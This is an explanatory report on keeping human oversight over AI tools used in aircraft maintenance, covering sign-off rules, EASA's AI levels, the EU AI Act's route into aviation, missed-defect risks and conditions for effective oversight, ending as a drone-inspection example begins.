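# Human oversight and operating limits for AI tools in safety-critical maintenance

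## How aircraft maintenance is signed off and where AI tools enter

Aircraft maintenance keeps an aircraft safe to fly throughout its operating life. The main European Union rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014), define maintenance as overhaul, repair, inspection, replacement, modification and the correction of defects, but exclude the routine inspection before a flight. The work ends with a release to service, a statement signed by an authorised person that the maintenance organisation did the work properly and the aircraft may fly.

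AI tools now supply some of the information behind a maintenance sign-off, but a person still signs. Some tools mark suspected damage in inspection images, some forecast when a component will fail, and some search the manuals. Human oversight here means a person's ability to understand, check, reject and stop what the tool does. What that involves depends on where in the job the tool is used and who relies on it.

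### From planned task to signature

*Annex I (Part-M)*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) edition of the airworthiness rules with added guidance, requires an airline to be approved as a continuing airworthiness management organisation or to share one within its corporate group. This organisation works out what maintenance each aircraft needs and when. A separately approved maintenance organisation, called a Part-145 organisation after the annex that governs it, does the work. It may belong to the airline or work under contract. Whoever performs a task is responsible for that task, while the airline remains accountable for the airworthiness of the whole aircraft. This division of duties does not include suppliers of software tools.

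Suppose the job is to inspect a composite rudder for water trapped in its honeycomb core. The inspection is in the aircraft's maintenance programme, a schedule that an aviation authority approves. The airworthiness management organisation orders the inspection when it is due.

Planners at the maintenance organisation then arrange people, tools, hangar space and manuals. The European Commission's regulation requires them to allow for fatigue when they schedule shifts. They also prepare a work card, which must either copy the instructions accurately from the approved maintenance data (the current manuals and instructions that maintenance must legally follow) or cite the exact passage that applies. Planners divide long tasks into stages so that the record shows that each one was completed.

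A mechanic first opens up access to the rudder. An inspector then carries out non-destructive testing, which looks for hidden damage without harming the part, and must be qualified in the particular method used. In this case the method is thermography, so the inspector warms the rudder and photographs it with an infrared camera in a cooler room. Water stores and conducts heat differently from dry core, so wet cells stand out in the image. The inspector decides whether the structure is sound, has damage within the allowed limits, or needs a closer look or a repair. If the inspector finds a new defect, the maintenance organisation must ask the airworthiness management organisation to agree to the repair. Afterwards the mechanic closes up the rudder, and somebody checks that no tools or loose parts remain inside and that every panel is back on.

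Who signs depends on the kind of visit. In line maintenance, the lighter work that fits around flights, the job is signed for by certifying staff, who are licensed and authorised to sign a release to service. In base maintenance of a large aircraft, the heavier work done in a hangar, support staff with mechanical or avionics licences first make sure that the relevant tasks and inspections met the required standard. A certifying engineer with a category C licence then signs for the whole visit. That engineer must also confirm that the customer's order is complete and consider the effect of any unfinished work, but need not have inspected each part personally.

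The organisation gives each certifying engineer a written authorisation that states its scope and limits. To keep it, the engineer needs at least six months of relevant experience in any two-year period, as well as recurrent training. The organisation keeps the detailed maintenance records for three years after the release.

Two details of the release rule matter for AI. First, the EU text requires certifying staff to have verified for themselves that the organisation properly carried out all the maintenance ordered. The UK CAA's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* allows release "when it has been verified", without specifying who must verify it, though authorised certifying staff must still issue the certificate. Second, both versions require that there be no *known* non-compliance that endangers flight safety, so a defect that everyone overlooked does not breach this condition. A signature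 can therefore be honest and lawful but still wrong, and checking the paperwork again won't reveal the mistake.

Critical maintenance tasks get an additional safeguard. The European Commission defines them as tasks that involve assembling or disturbing a system or part of an aircraft, engine or propeller in such a way that an error could directly endanger flight safety. Reconnecting a flight control is a typical example. After any such task, the organisation must apply an error-capturing method, commonly an inspection by a second person. Examining a thermal image involves no assembly or disturbance, so on a plain reading of the definition, overlooking damage in the image is not an error in a critical maintenance task, even if the damage is as dangerous as a badly fitted bolt. The critical-task rule therefore doesn't require a second reading of the images, though an organisation can still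 order one.

### Where the tools enter

Image and sensor inspection tools are used when the inspector makes a judgement. In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA worked through a thermography tool of this kind as a design exercise, not as a product in service. The tool takes an infrared image, highlights suspect areas on it, and estimates the type and severity of the damage. It could also show earlier repairs and the allowable damage size in those areas, which inspectors now look up by hand. EASA put the tool at level 1B on its scale of AI levels because it supports a decision that the inspector still makes and signs.

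*How AI is already changing commercial aviation*, a 2026 trade-press overview in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that many operators now use drones to photograph the outside of an aircraft and software to compare the pictures with earlier inspections or known damage patterns and pick out areas for a closer look. Experienced inspectors still determine whether the aircraft is airworthy. The article names no operator and gives no detection rates, so it provides some evidence that airlines use these systems but none about how well they work.

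Engineers who plan maintenance are typically the ones who use failure forecasting, before anyone has written a work card. Aircraft sensors record data such as engine vibration and hydraulic pressure on every flight. A slight rise in vibration may mean little by itself, but when compared with the history of similar aircraft, it can indicate that a part is starting to deteriorate. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes this as one of the most practical current uses of AI in aviation, since airlines can then replace the part during planned downtime.

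EASA's example is a tool that forecasts corrosion. The agency considered having it send the engineer either a regular report on the state of the aircraft or a warning only when an area passes an alert threshold. With warnings alone, the engineer normally receives nothing and has no easy way to tell a healthy aircraft from a faulty forecast. EASA points out that people can always inspect an area without a request from the system, or reject a request, but an engineer needs some reason to order an unprompted inspection.

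Mechanics can use language-model assistants to get information from the manual by asking questions in ordinary language. A language model is a program that composes text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. Bjerregaard's *MRO Industry Expands Potential AI Use Cases* describes a project at AFI KLM E&M, the maintenance business of the Air France-KLM group, to help technicians find the correct parts and documentation. Mechanics must work from current and applicable maintenance data. If an assistant's answer omits a warning or draws on an old revision, the mechanic can depart from the approved data without noticing.

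### Software that learns, and the two ways it goes wrong

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote. An engineer states a requirement, such as an alert when hydraulic pressure drops below a set value. A programmer turns the requirement into code, and a tester can trace the code back to it.

A model that learns from examples contains no such rule to trace. In supervised learning, the method that EASA's 2024 paper covers in most depth, developers collect examples labeled with the right answer, such as thermal images on which experts have marked the damage. They run the images through the model and use a formula called a cost function to measure how far its output is from the experts' marks. The learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink that gap. The trained model performs well on images like those in the collection, but it is a large set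 of numbers and contains no statement of what a wet honeycomb cell looks like.

EASA (2026) summarised several resulting difficulties in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Performance depends heavily on the data used in training and in operation. Written requirements may not fully describe the tool's behaviour. A change in operating context, data quality or model version can make the results less reliable. For example, a model trained on carbon-fibre panels might perform badly on bonded aluminium, and the image on the inspector's screen might give no sign of the problem.

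An inspection tool or an inspector can miss a real defect (a false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false alarm). Many detection models give each area a score, and the developers choose the score above which the tool flags the area, so for a given model, fewer misses generally mean more false alarms.

Suppose an airline inspects 1,000 panels, 10 of which have defects. The tool flags 9 of the defective panels and 50 of the 990 sound ones. The inspector now has 59 flagged panels to check, and only 9 of them, about 15%, have defects. The remaining defect is among the 941 panels the tool didn't flag. An inspector who checks only the flagged panels will miss it, however careful they are. To find it, they would have to look closely at the unflagged panels too, 940 of which are sound.

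Missed defects are much more serious than false alarms. False alarms take up working hours and can keep an aircraft on the ground, and enough of them may lead people to discount the tool. Missed defects directly affect safety because designers rely on inspections to justify letting aircraft fly with small flaws. Under this damage-tolerance concept, as EASA explains in its thermography example, many inspections exist to catch damage before it grows to a critical size. If an inspection misses the damage, it can keep growing until the next inspection.

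### A principle that still needs a decision, a person and a test

The idea that AI should serve human judgement has an official European form. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission appointed, presented the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), under which trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The group set seven requirements:

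- human agency and oversight, so that people keep their own judgement and can supervise the system
- safety and technical robustness, including resistance to attack
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
- transparency about the system and its outputs
- fairness, which takes in diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the well-being of society and the environment
- accountability for what the system does

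The group later turned these into a list of self-assessment questions, which EASA adapted to aviation in an annex to its 2024 paper. The original list includes a question about a "stop button", but EASA prefers the ability to override an operation safely, since an abrupt stop doesn't suit every system. EASA addresses over-reliance through in-service monitoring and training. Under the original list, developers also classify their oversight with labels such as "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person takes part in each decision. EASA left those labels out of its own objectives and asks applicants who use them to define them.

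Human agency and oversight is the requirement closest to the rudder inspection. The expert group's wording, which PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces, begins "AI systems should support human autonomy and decision-making". This principle is uncontroversial, but it settles very little. One airline could have its inspector read every thermal image unaided and record a verdict before seeing the tool's highlights. Another could show the inspector only the images the tool has flagged. Both could claim to support human decision-making, and both would have a qualified person sign. But at the second airline, a defect the tool misses will pass inspection because no person sees the image.

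To tell the two hangars apart, someone has to specify the details that the principle leaves open. Here, the decision is whether the rudder is sound, has allowable damage, or needs further work, and the person making it is an inspector with a thermography qualification for that type of structure. One possible test is to mix in images of real defects that the tool has wrongly passed and count how many the inspector catches. The airline would have to set the pass mark beforehand. With these details specified, an airline can fail the requirement, and the second hangar would fail it.

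EASA made a similar point in the September conference paper, telling aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It called for a clear and workable human role, with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and suggested that authorities ask applicants whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The paper is a contribution to discussion and is not binding. Judging whether the human role is realistic will get harder, though, because the draft concept paper that EASA (2026) put out for comment until 12 August extends to systems whose human user may be remote or absent.

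EASA expected the rudder thermography tool to make inspections more consistent, because inspectors' attention varies over the day and a lot of maintenance happens at night. It also warned of automation bias, where inspectors who are very confident in the tool may check less thoroughly, and observed that organisations already have safety management systems for such human-factors risks. The tool is therefore meant to compensate for tired inspectors, who are also the main protection against defects it misses. An inspector might still check thoroughly at four in the morning, but their signature on the work card is not evidence that they did.

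## Which rules govern an AI maintenance tool

A European maintenance organisation that starts using an AI tool in October 2026 must comply with the ordinary maintenance regulation, which does not mention AI, and a modest staff-training duty in the EU's AI Act. Almost everything else aviation regulators have published on AI is a proposal or guidance. Proposals have no legal force until adopted, and an organisation can depart from guidance, though its aviation authority may well ask why.

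### Existing maintenance law

The EU maintenance regulation covers the tools an organisation uses in approved work and makes no exception for software. The organisation must use any tool the manufacturer specifies, unless its aviation authority agrees to an alternative through the procedures in the organisation's exposition, the approved handbook that describes how it works. The organisation must also control its tools, calibrate them to an officially recognised standard often enough to keep them accurate, and keep the records.

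Calibrating the infrared camera for the rudder inspection described earlier is routine. A technician points it at a source of known temperature and corrects any error. The regulation specifies no standard for the trained model that marks the images, and the model can miss wet cells even when the camera is perfectly calibrated. An organisation can still treat the model as a controlled tool by recording its version, restricting who may change it, and running a fixed set of reference images through it after each update. The calibration rule doesn't explicitly require these steps, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue from the general duty to keep tools accurate.

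The duty to follow approved maintenance data is more specific. If the manual requires the inspector to examine every thermal image, a hangar that shows its inspector only the flagged images breaks the regulation, however good its software is. If the manual requires a thermographic inspection for trapped water without specifying that every image be examined, it is less clear whether showing only flagged images is allowed, and the organisation would be wise to ask the manufacturer before changing the method.

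The regulation also requires a management system that identifies hazards, assesses the risks and checks that the precautions work. A new inspection tool should go through that process. Since 22 February 2026, separate EU rules known as Part-IS have required maintenance and airworthiness management organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety. A supplier's ability to change a model remotely is one such risk.

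The organisation that uses the tool is responsible for all of these duties. If it needs the supplier's test results or advance notice of a new model version, it has to secure them in the contract.

### The AI Act's route into aviation

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 deals with human oversight. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

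- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

An inspector with these abilities could reject a false highlight from the rudder tool. The list helps less when the tool misses a defect, because there is no highlight to reject. The inspector would then have to know the tool's limits and resist automation bias, and Article 14 does not specify how many misses an inspector should catch.

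Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft maintenance. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and medical devices, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. Section B covers sectors with their own approval systems, including cars, trains, ships and aircraft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. Under the amended text, high-risk systems in Section B products are subject mainly to the classification rule, a new article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, most of which amend other laws. The entry for aviation safety law covers only the design, production and sale of unmanned aircraft, so it doesn't apply to airliners or hangar equipment.

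The AI Act affects maintenance through Article 108, which amends the aviation Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139. The Commission adopts detailed rules, such as the maintenance regulation, under that law. When it writes airworthiness rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. This duty binds the Commission, so a mechanic or hangar manager can't breach it. According to the Omnibus's explanatory text, the Commission must also respect aviation's technical character and not interfere with its existing approval and enforcement arrangements.

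The Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, on aircrew, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The original Article 108 already set this duty for airworthiness, so for maintenance the Omnibus changed only the start date. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026.

The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I. The second date is not a deadline for aircraft maintenance tools, because the Commission must consider Article 14 only when it adopts relevant aviation rules, and the amended text sets no date for adopting any. For machinery, which the Omnibus moved into Section B, the Commission must adopt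 acts that write the AI Act's requirements into machinery law, and those acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

The machinery acts must also reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, system logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The aviation text refers only to the design requirements, so a maintenance organisation has to look to aviation law on those other subjects.

### Whether a hangar tool counts

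Article 108 concerns only AI systems that are "safety components". The European Union's Omnibus redefines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The definition excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

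A thermography tool is meant to find dangerous damage, so it seems to have the purpose the definition requires. It is less clear that the tool is a "component", because it stays in the hangar when the aircraft flies. A supplier could argue that it is no more a component of the aircraft than the inspector's torch is. But the definition also includes components of an AI system, and the image-reading model is a component of the inspection system. The supplier's reading seems more natural, because the Act ties this kind of high-risk status to regulated products, but the text doesn't settle the question for ground equipment. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the amendments, listed guidelines on high-risk classification among the documents the Commission was still preparing.

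The supplier's description of a tool won't always decide which rules apply. A company might sell a manual-search tool as user assistance, but if a wrong answer could lead a mechanic to skip a safety step, the tool's failure could endanger people. It would still be unclear whether the tool is a "component".

Other parts of the AI Act can apply to a maintenance organisation or its supplier whatever the answer to that question. Article 4 requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to develop their staff's AI literacy, taking account of the staff's experience and the setting in which they use the system. The European Commission had proposed moving this duty to itself and the member states, but the final law keeps a weaker version of it on companies, which don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Older advice that refers to a "sufficient level" of literacy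 is based on the previous wording.

Suppliers of tools that generate text, including language-model tools for searching manuals, must generally mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Suppliers with tools on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

AI software that scores an airline's inspectors could also be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. Article 14 would then apply to it directly from 2 December 2027. Software that measures how many defects an inspector misses could therefore face stricter AI rules than the tool that reads the images.

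### EASA's proposed rules and its concept papers

EASA is developing the aviation version of these requirements under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link the task to the chapter of the AI Act that contains Article 14. EASA intends the first proposal to support the aviation domains listed in Article 108 and to allow for others later. The Omnibus added domains to that list eight months after EASA published the terms of reference.

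That first proposal is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). It consists of detailed specifications, guidance and "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods that a regulator will accept as meeting a rule. An organisation may propose a different method if it can show that it also meets the rule. The news site Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which work with a person as a team. It deals with human factors, ethics and AI assurance, meaning the evidence that a system performs as intended.

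EASA described the proposed requirements in more detail in *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation-training publisher Halldale. Regulators would classify a system by how much authority it has and then set the evidence they require according to its effect on safety. Organisations would have to define the conditions in which the system operates and show that the training and test data represent them. Once the system is in service, they would need measurable performance indicators, a way to detect deviations, and records that an investigator could trace.

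On human factors, EASA wants operators to understand the system's limitations and be able to intervene safely when necessary. It presents human-centred design and explainability (being able to find out why a system produced a result) as ways to achieve this. For the rudder tool, a highlight on the screen would probably not be enough. The inspector would also need to know, for example, that developers had never tested the model on bonded aluminium.

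EASA would initially limit how safety-critical an AI system's function may be, and it would not allow a model to keep learning while in use. A supplier could still retrain the rudder model on new images, but only offline, and it would have to introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. This suits maintenance well, because an organisation can't rely on test results if the model keeps changing after the tests.

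The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants tighter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. It said AI used in maintenance, among other areas, should meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and it considers "black box" systems unsuitable there.

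Holding AI tools to equal standards is a reasonable safety target, but trained models are hard to assess by the same methods because they contain no written rules to trace. A strict ban on systems whose decision-making people can't follow could exclude most image-recognition tools, including some that find more damage than a tired inspector does. EASA's alternative of restricted use, testing and monitoring would allow these tools, but it depends on organisations monitoring them properly.

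The consultation on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA's system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to the comments. EASA had not yet published a second proposal, planned for 2026, which is to apply the general framework to each aviation domain. Maintenance organisations need that second proposal more than the first, because it should show which approvals, procedures and staff the requirements would affect. Until EASA links the framework to the maintenance regulation, the specifications in NPA 2025-07 create no duties for these organisations, even if EASA finalises them.

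EASA's concept papers are guidance. EASA published Issue 02 on 6 March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). It covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and contains the thermography example. Proposed Issue 03, a draft that EASA released in June 2026, adds Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation. The draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. It is the last concept paper planned under EASA's current AI roadmap. Developers of a Level 1 inspection tool can work from Issue 02 for now and use the draft to see how EASA's guidance may change.

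Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, also lists trustworthy AI tools as part of the agency's 2024–2027 work, separate from RMT.0742. Software used in hangars could conceivably fall under either.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

US law treats maintenance tools much as European law does. Part 43 of the federal aviation regulations requires mechanics to follow the manufacturer's current manual or other methods acceptable to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If the manufacturer recommends special equipment, mechanics must use it or an equivalent that the FAA accepts. An AI tool that replaces recommended inspection equipment would have to meet that test.

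The FAA's AI policy concentrates on aircraft. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes models that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automated tasks into four categories, based on whether the pilot has to supervise the automation and whether the pilot can still do the task. The framework covers aircraft systems and their pilots, and sets no requirements for maintenance tools.

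The FAA wants people to specify which task they are automating, because broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft" don't lead to a suitable set of requirements. This idea is also useful in a hangar, where "AI inspection" is too broad in the same way. A description such as "marks suspected water in thermal images of composite rudders" specifies a task that somebody can test.

The FAA also advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can give users a false idea of what a system can do. EASA, however, calls its Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The difference is mostly in vocabulary, but it could cause problems for a supplier that sells to both markets.

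The UK kept the EU maintenance regulation when it left the Union and now has its own version, so the duties on tools, calibration and maintenance data still apply there. The AI Act is not part of UK law. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has published five principles for AI and automation in CAP2970. These are guidance and don't change the maintenance rules.

The UK Military Aviation Authority gives more technical guidance in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice issued on 10 October. It covers AI in systems that affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The notice was written for design approval, though the regulator suggests that its principles may be useful elsewhere. The notice recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within defined conditions, with conventionally built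 safety monitors to limit what the whole system can do. The regulator accepts that nobody can test an AI system in every foreseeable condition, so developers should plan for unexpected behaviour and, once the system is in service, keep looking for evidence that it is unsafe.

When AI supplements or replaces an existing method, including a human decision, the Military Aviation Authority expects developers to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new arrangement performs at least as well overall. For the rudder, this would mean comparing an inspector who uses the tool with an inspector working alone. The test is sensible, but many organisations would first have to find out how much damage their inspectors miss without the tool.

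The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Source | Binding force | What it demands of a maintenance organisation now |
|---|---|---|
| EU maintenance regulation and Part-IS | Law in force | Use accepted tools, control and calibrate them, follow approved maintenance data, and manage safety and information-security risks |
| AI Act, Article 4, as amended by the European Union | Law in force | Take measures to develop the AI literacy of staff who use AI systems |
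| AI Act, Article 14, through Article 108 | Binds the Commission when it writes relevant aviation rules | Nothing directly |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Nothing yet |
| EASA's concept papers | Guidance (Issue 02) and draft guidance (Proposed Issue 03) | Nothing mandatory |
| US Part 43 | Law in force in the US | Follow the current manual or another accepted method, and use the recommended special equipment or an accepted equivalent |
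| FAA's AI roadmap and automation framework | Guidance on aircraft systems | Nothing specific to hangar tools |
| UK maintenance regulation | Law in force in the UK | Control and calibrate tools, and follow approved maintenance data |
| UK CAA's CAP2970 | Guidance | Nothing mandatory |
| Military Aviation Authority's notice | Guidance on military design approval | Nothing specific to hangar tools |

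## Deciding what the tool may decide and what a person must sign

No rule now in force sets out how a maintenance organisation should divide decisions between its staff and an AI tool. Certifying staff make the final decision, the release to service, but many smaller decisions come before it, and software can take over some of these without anyone agreeing to it. The organisation therefore needs to settle who has authority over each decision. EASA's 2024 concept paper defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the other party's approval.

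### Listing every decision

In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to write a concept of operations, which describes how people will use a system. This document lists the users and their main tasks, breaks those tasks into smaller ones, and assigns each to a person or the system. It also covers what happens when the system performs badly. EASA wants user representatives to take part from planning through approval.

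A maintenance organisation can go through each of its jobs in order and note every point where a different choice would change what happens to the aircraft. For each of these decisions, it records who makes it, who can reverse it and until when, and who is accountable if it is wrong. Software counts as making a decision whenever its output takes effect without a person's approval.

Some decisions are easy to overlook because people make them long before the inspection. An engineer who reduces false alarms by raising the score at which an image tool marks damage is also deciding that the tool will leave fainter signs of damage unmarked on every later aircraft. The inspector can't reverse that decision and may not know about it. The list should name the person with the authority to accept the extra risk.

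The list also needs an entry for when the tool reports nothing. If nobody looks at the areas the tool leaves unmarked, the tool has in effect decided that they are sound.

The time limit on reversing a decision matters because mistakes are harder to correct once the aircraft leaves the hangar. Until then, an inspector can change a wrong verdict in minutes. After that, someone has to discover the mistake and ground the aircraft, which may already have made several flights.

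Software can't hold a maintenance authorisation, so a person or an approved organisation must be accountable for every decision, including those the software makes. EASA considers that AI at Levels 1 and 2 leaves existing accountability unchanged, and that Level 3 needs separate consideration. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that aviation authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

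### EASA's AI levels

EASA's levels describe how much of a task the system takes on and how closely a person controls it. They draw on a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, which divides work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The table lists the levels from the 2024 concept paper, which start at Level 1A, and adds the Level 0 that EASA described in September.

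| AI level | What the system does | The user's authority | Question that separates it from the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | No direct user | Does a person use the system directly? |
| 1A | Organises, adds to or predicts information for the user | Full | Does it help the user choose between options? |
| 1B | Supports the user's choice, for example by suggesting an option | Full | Does it make decisions or carry them out automatically? |
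| 2A | Decides or acts automatically, while the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full | Does it make some decisions with relative independence? |
| 2B | Shares the task with the user and makes some decisions itself, while the user can still intervene in every action | Partial | Can the user override it only in selected cases, after an alert? |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can override it when safety or security requires | Limited | Does it operate with no user involved? |
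| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | |

A tool that forecasts hydraulic pump failures is at Level 1A if it shows a planner the chance that a pump will fail in the next 200 flights, and at 1B if it also recommends replacing the pump on Thursday night. At 2A it would book the hangar and order the part, and the planner could check and cancel each booking. At 2B the tool and the planner would together rearrange work across the fleet as conditions changed, and the tool would make some of the choices itself. At 3A the planner would step in only after an alert, and at 3B there would be no planner.

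The boundary between Levels 0 and 1 is less clear than the table suggests. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the opening chapters of EASA's draft Issue 03, bases it only on whether a user is in direct contact with the system. EASA's conference paper also requires that a Level 0 system have no link to decision-making. A program that deletes blurred photographs before an inspector opens the file has no direct user, but it affects what the inspector can find. It therefore meets the blog post's description of Level 0 but not the conference paper's.

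The draft also changes how EASA describes the higher levels. According to the blog post, EASA now uses "human-AI teaming" for Level 2B, whereas in Issue 02 the term covered all of Level 2. For Level 3, the draft adds remote oversight, in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which a separate system does the monitoring instead of a person. In a hangar, the second would mean one piece of software checking another.

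Under EASA's rules, a system that fits several levels takes the highest, and so does one whose level is in doubt. The level stays fixed in service, even if staff use only the simpler functions on a given day.

The rule about doubt is useful because Issue 02 is inconsistent about automatic actions. In one passage, the user carries out every action at Level 1. A later note allows automatic action at Level 1, while the guidance on Level 2A covers systems that automatically carry out a person's decision. If an inspector accepts a damage mark and the software then issues the repair order, the tool could be classed as Level 1 or Level 2A, so the organisation should treat it as 2A.

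EASA warns developers against dividing a system into very small functions, because functions that no user is meant to supervise could then give the system too high a level. That is sensible for a flight computer, but in an inspection tool, the small function that selects which photographs to show may be the one that most needs supervision. An organisation's list of decisions should therefore be more detailed than the analysis behind the tool's official level.

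### What maintenance law allows at each level

The concept paper briefly examines how these levels fit the EU maintenance regulation. As EASA describes it, the regulation assumes that a person signs for each finished task and that a person then releases the aircraft.

Level 1 tools fit this arrangement because a person still closes every task. EASA expects that these tools will not require a change to the regulation, whose existing provisions on software and test equipment could cover them.

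At Level 2, a person has to sign for work that the system did. EASA thinks current law may permit this but may limit what the system can do. The practical limit is probably what a person can check afterwards. If a robot repairs a scratch on the outside of a wing, an inspector can examine the result. If it seals a joint inside a cavity and closes the panel, the signer may have only the robot's own record, which is weak support for certifying that the organisation did the work properly.

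Level 3 doesn't fit the regulation and would require major changes. According to EASA, "withdrawal from service by systems finding lack of airworthiness" would replace release by a person. An aircraft in maintenance now stays on the ground until a person states that it may fly, whereas under Level 3 it would keep flying until a system found something wrong.

If an inspector falls ill before signing, the aircraft stays on the ground, but if a monitoring system stops working without raising an alarm, the aircraft keeps flying and its record looks the same as a healthy aircraft's. Designers could reduce this risk by treating a loss of monitoring as a reason to withdraw the aircraft from service, but they would have to detect the loss reliably.

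Changing the rule in Europe would also not be enough. EASA points out that more than a hundred countries register aircraft and oversee their maintenance, while about a dozen certify the designs of large aeroplanes. Some of the countries that oversee maintenance have completely different regulations, so an airline whose aircraft move between registers could not rely on a European rule alone.

This March 2024 analysis covers what EASA anticipated, so it isn't a ruling on any particular tool. It also focuses on whether a person closes the task, which someone can do while knowing very little about what the tool did.

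### Whether a signature secures control

There is a reasonable case for relying on the signature. The aircraft can't legally leave without it, and the signer can refuse without understanding the software. Signers can also lose their authorisation, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out a stricter standard, drawing on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that it is effective only if the overseer meets four conditions:

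- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or the effects it has.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can choose a course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to do the job properly.

This is a conceptual argument supported by earlier research, not by tests on inspectors. It is still useful in a hangar because it distinguishes between failures that look the same on a signed work card.

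The signature gives certifying staff causal power because they can withhold it. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Refusing to sign would be a pseudo-option if managers routinely found another engineer to sign without anyone looking into the objection.

It is harder to ensure that the person signing knows enough to judge the work. An engineer who releases an aircraft after a hangar visit relies largely on other people's records, and a record that says "inspection complete" doesn't show whether anyone looked at the photographs the tool didn't mark. The inspector's knowledge depends on what the tool displays. It can also depend on when the inspector sees the tool's output, because people who see a system's output first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers form their own view of a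 case before they see the output.

Another of their suggestions, preselecting the outputs for review, could be harmful in an inspection. It is meant to improve the overseer's knowledge, and their example is a recruitment tool that removes the obviously fair decisions so that a person can concentrate on the rest. They say that their suggestions won't suit every situation. An inspection tool that removes the apparently undamaged areas also removes any defects it has missed, so the inspector would know more about the marked areas but nothing about the others.

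Self-control depends on working conditions as well as character. Sterz and colleagues mention severe lack of sleep, and work so dull that a normal person's attention wanders. An inspector looking through hundreds of photographs of undamaged aluminium at night could face both, and may eventually fail the self-control condition despite being competent and conscientious.

Conflicting duties can weaken a person's intention to check the tool carefully. An inspector who must both check the tool and get the aircraft out by six o'clock has a reason to accept a clean result. Sterz and colleagues note that people may also avoid overriding a system they disagree with if they would then have to file a report. A hangar would create this problem if inspectors had to write an explanation only when they found damage that the software hadn't marked.

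Requiring a person's signature guarantees, at most, that the person can stop a release. It may also encourage care, because people who expect to justify their conduct can become more attentive, though also more stressed. It can't give the signer information that the procedure doesn't provide, or keep a tired person alert.

The argument also affects who should answer for a mistake. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for something only if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. On this view, an inspector whose procedure hid the relevant photograph would not be morally responsible for missing the damage it showed, though whoever wrote the procedure might be. They caution against treating this as a legal definition, and the signer may well still be legally accountable. But an organisation shouldn't list someone as answerable for a decision unless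 it gives them the means to make it well.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of human oversight as a matter of degree and don't say how much is enough. An organisation has to set that level for each task, and it should be higher where the tool could miss a crack in a wing than where it could miss a scratch in the paint.

### A drone inspection, decision by decision

Suppose a drone photographs the outside of an airliner during a hangar visit and software marks possible dents and lightning damage. An inspector reviews the photographs, and certifying staff release the aircraft. The example doesn't describe an approved programme, and it assumes that the approved maintenance data allow staff to do this inspection from photographs.

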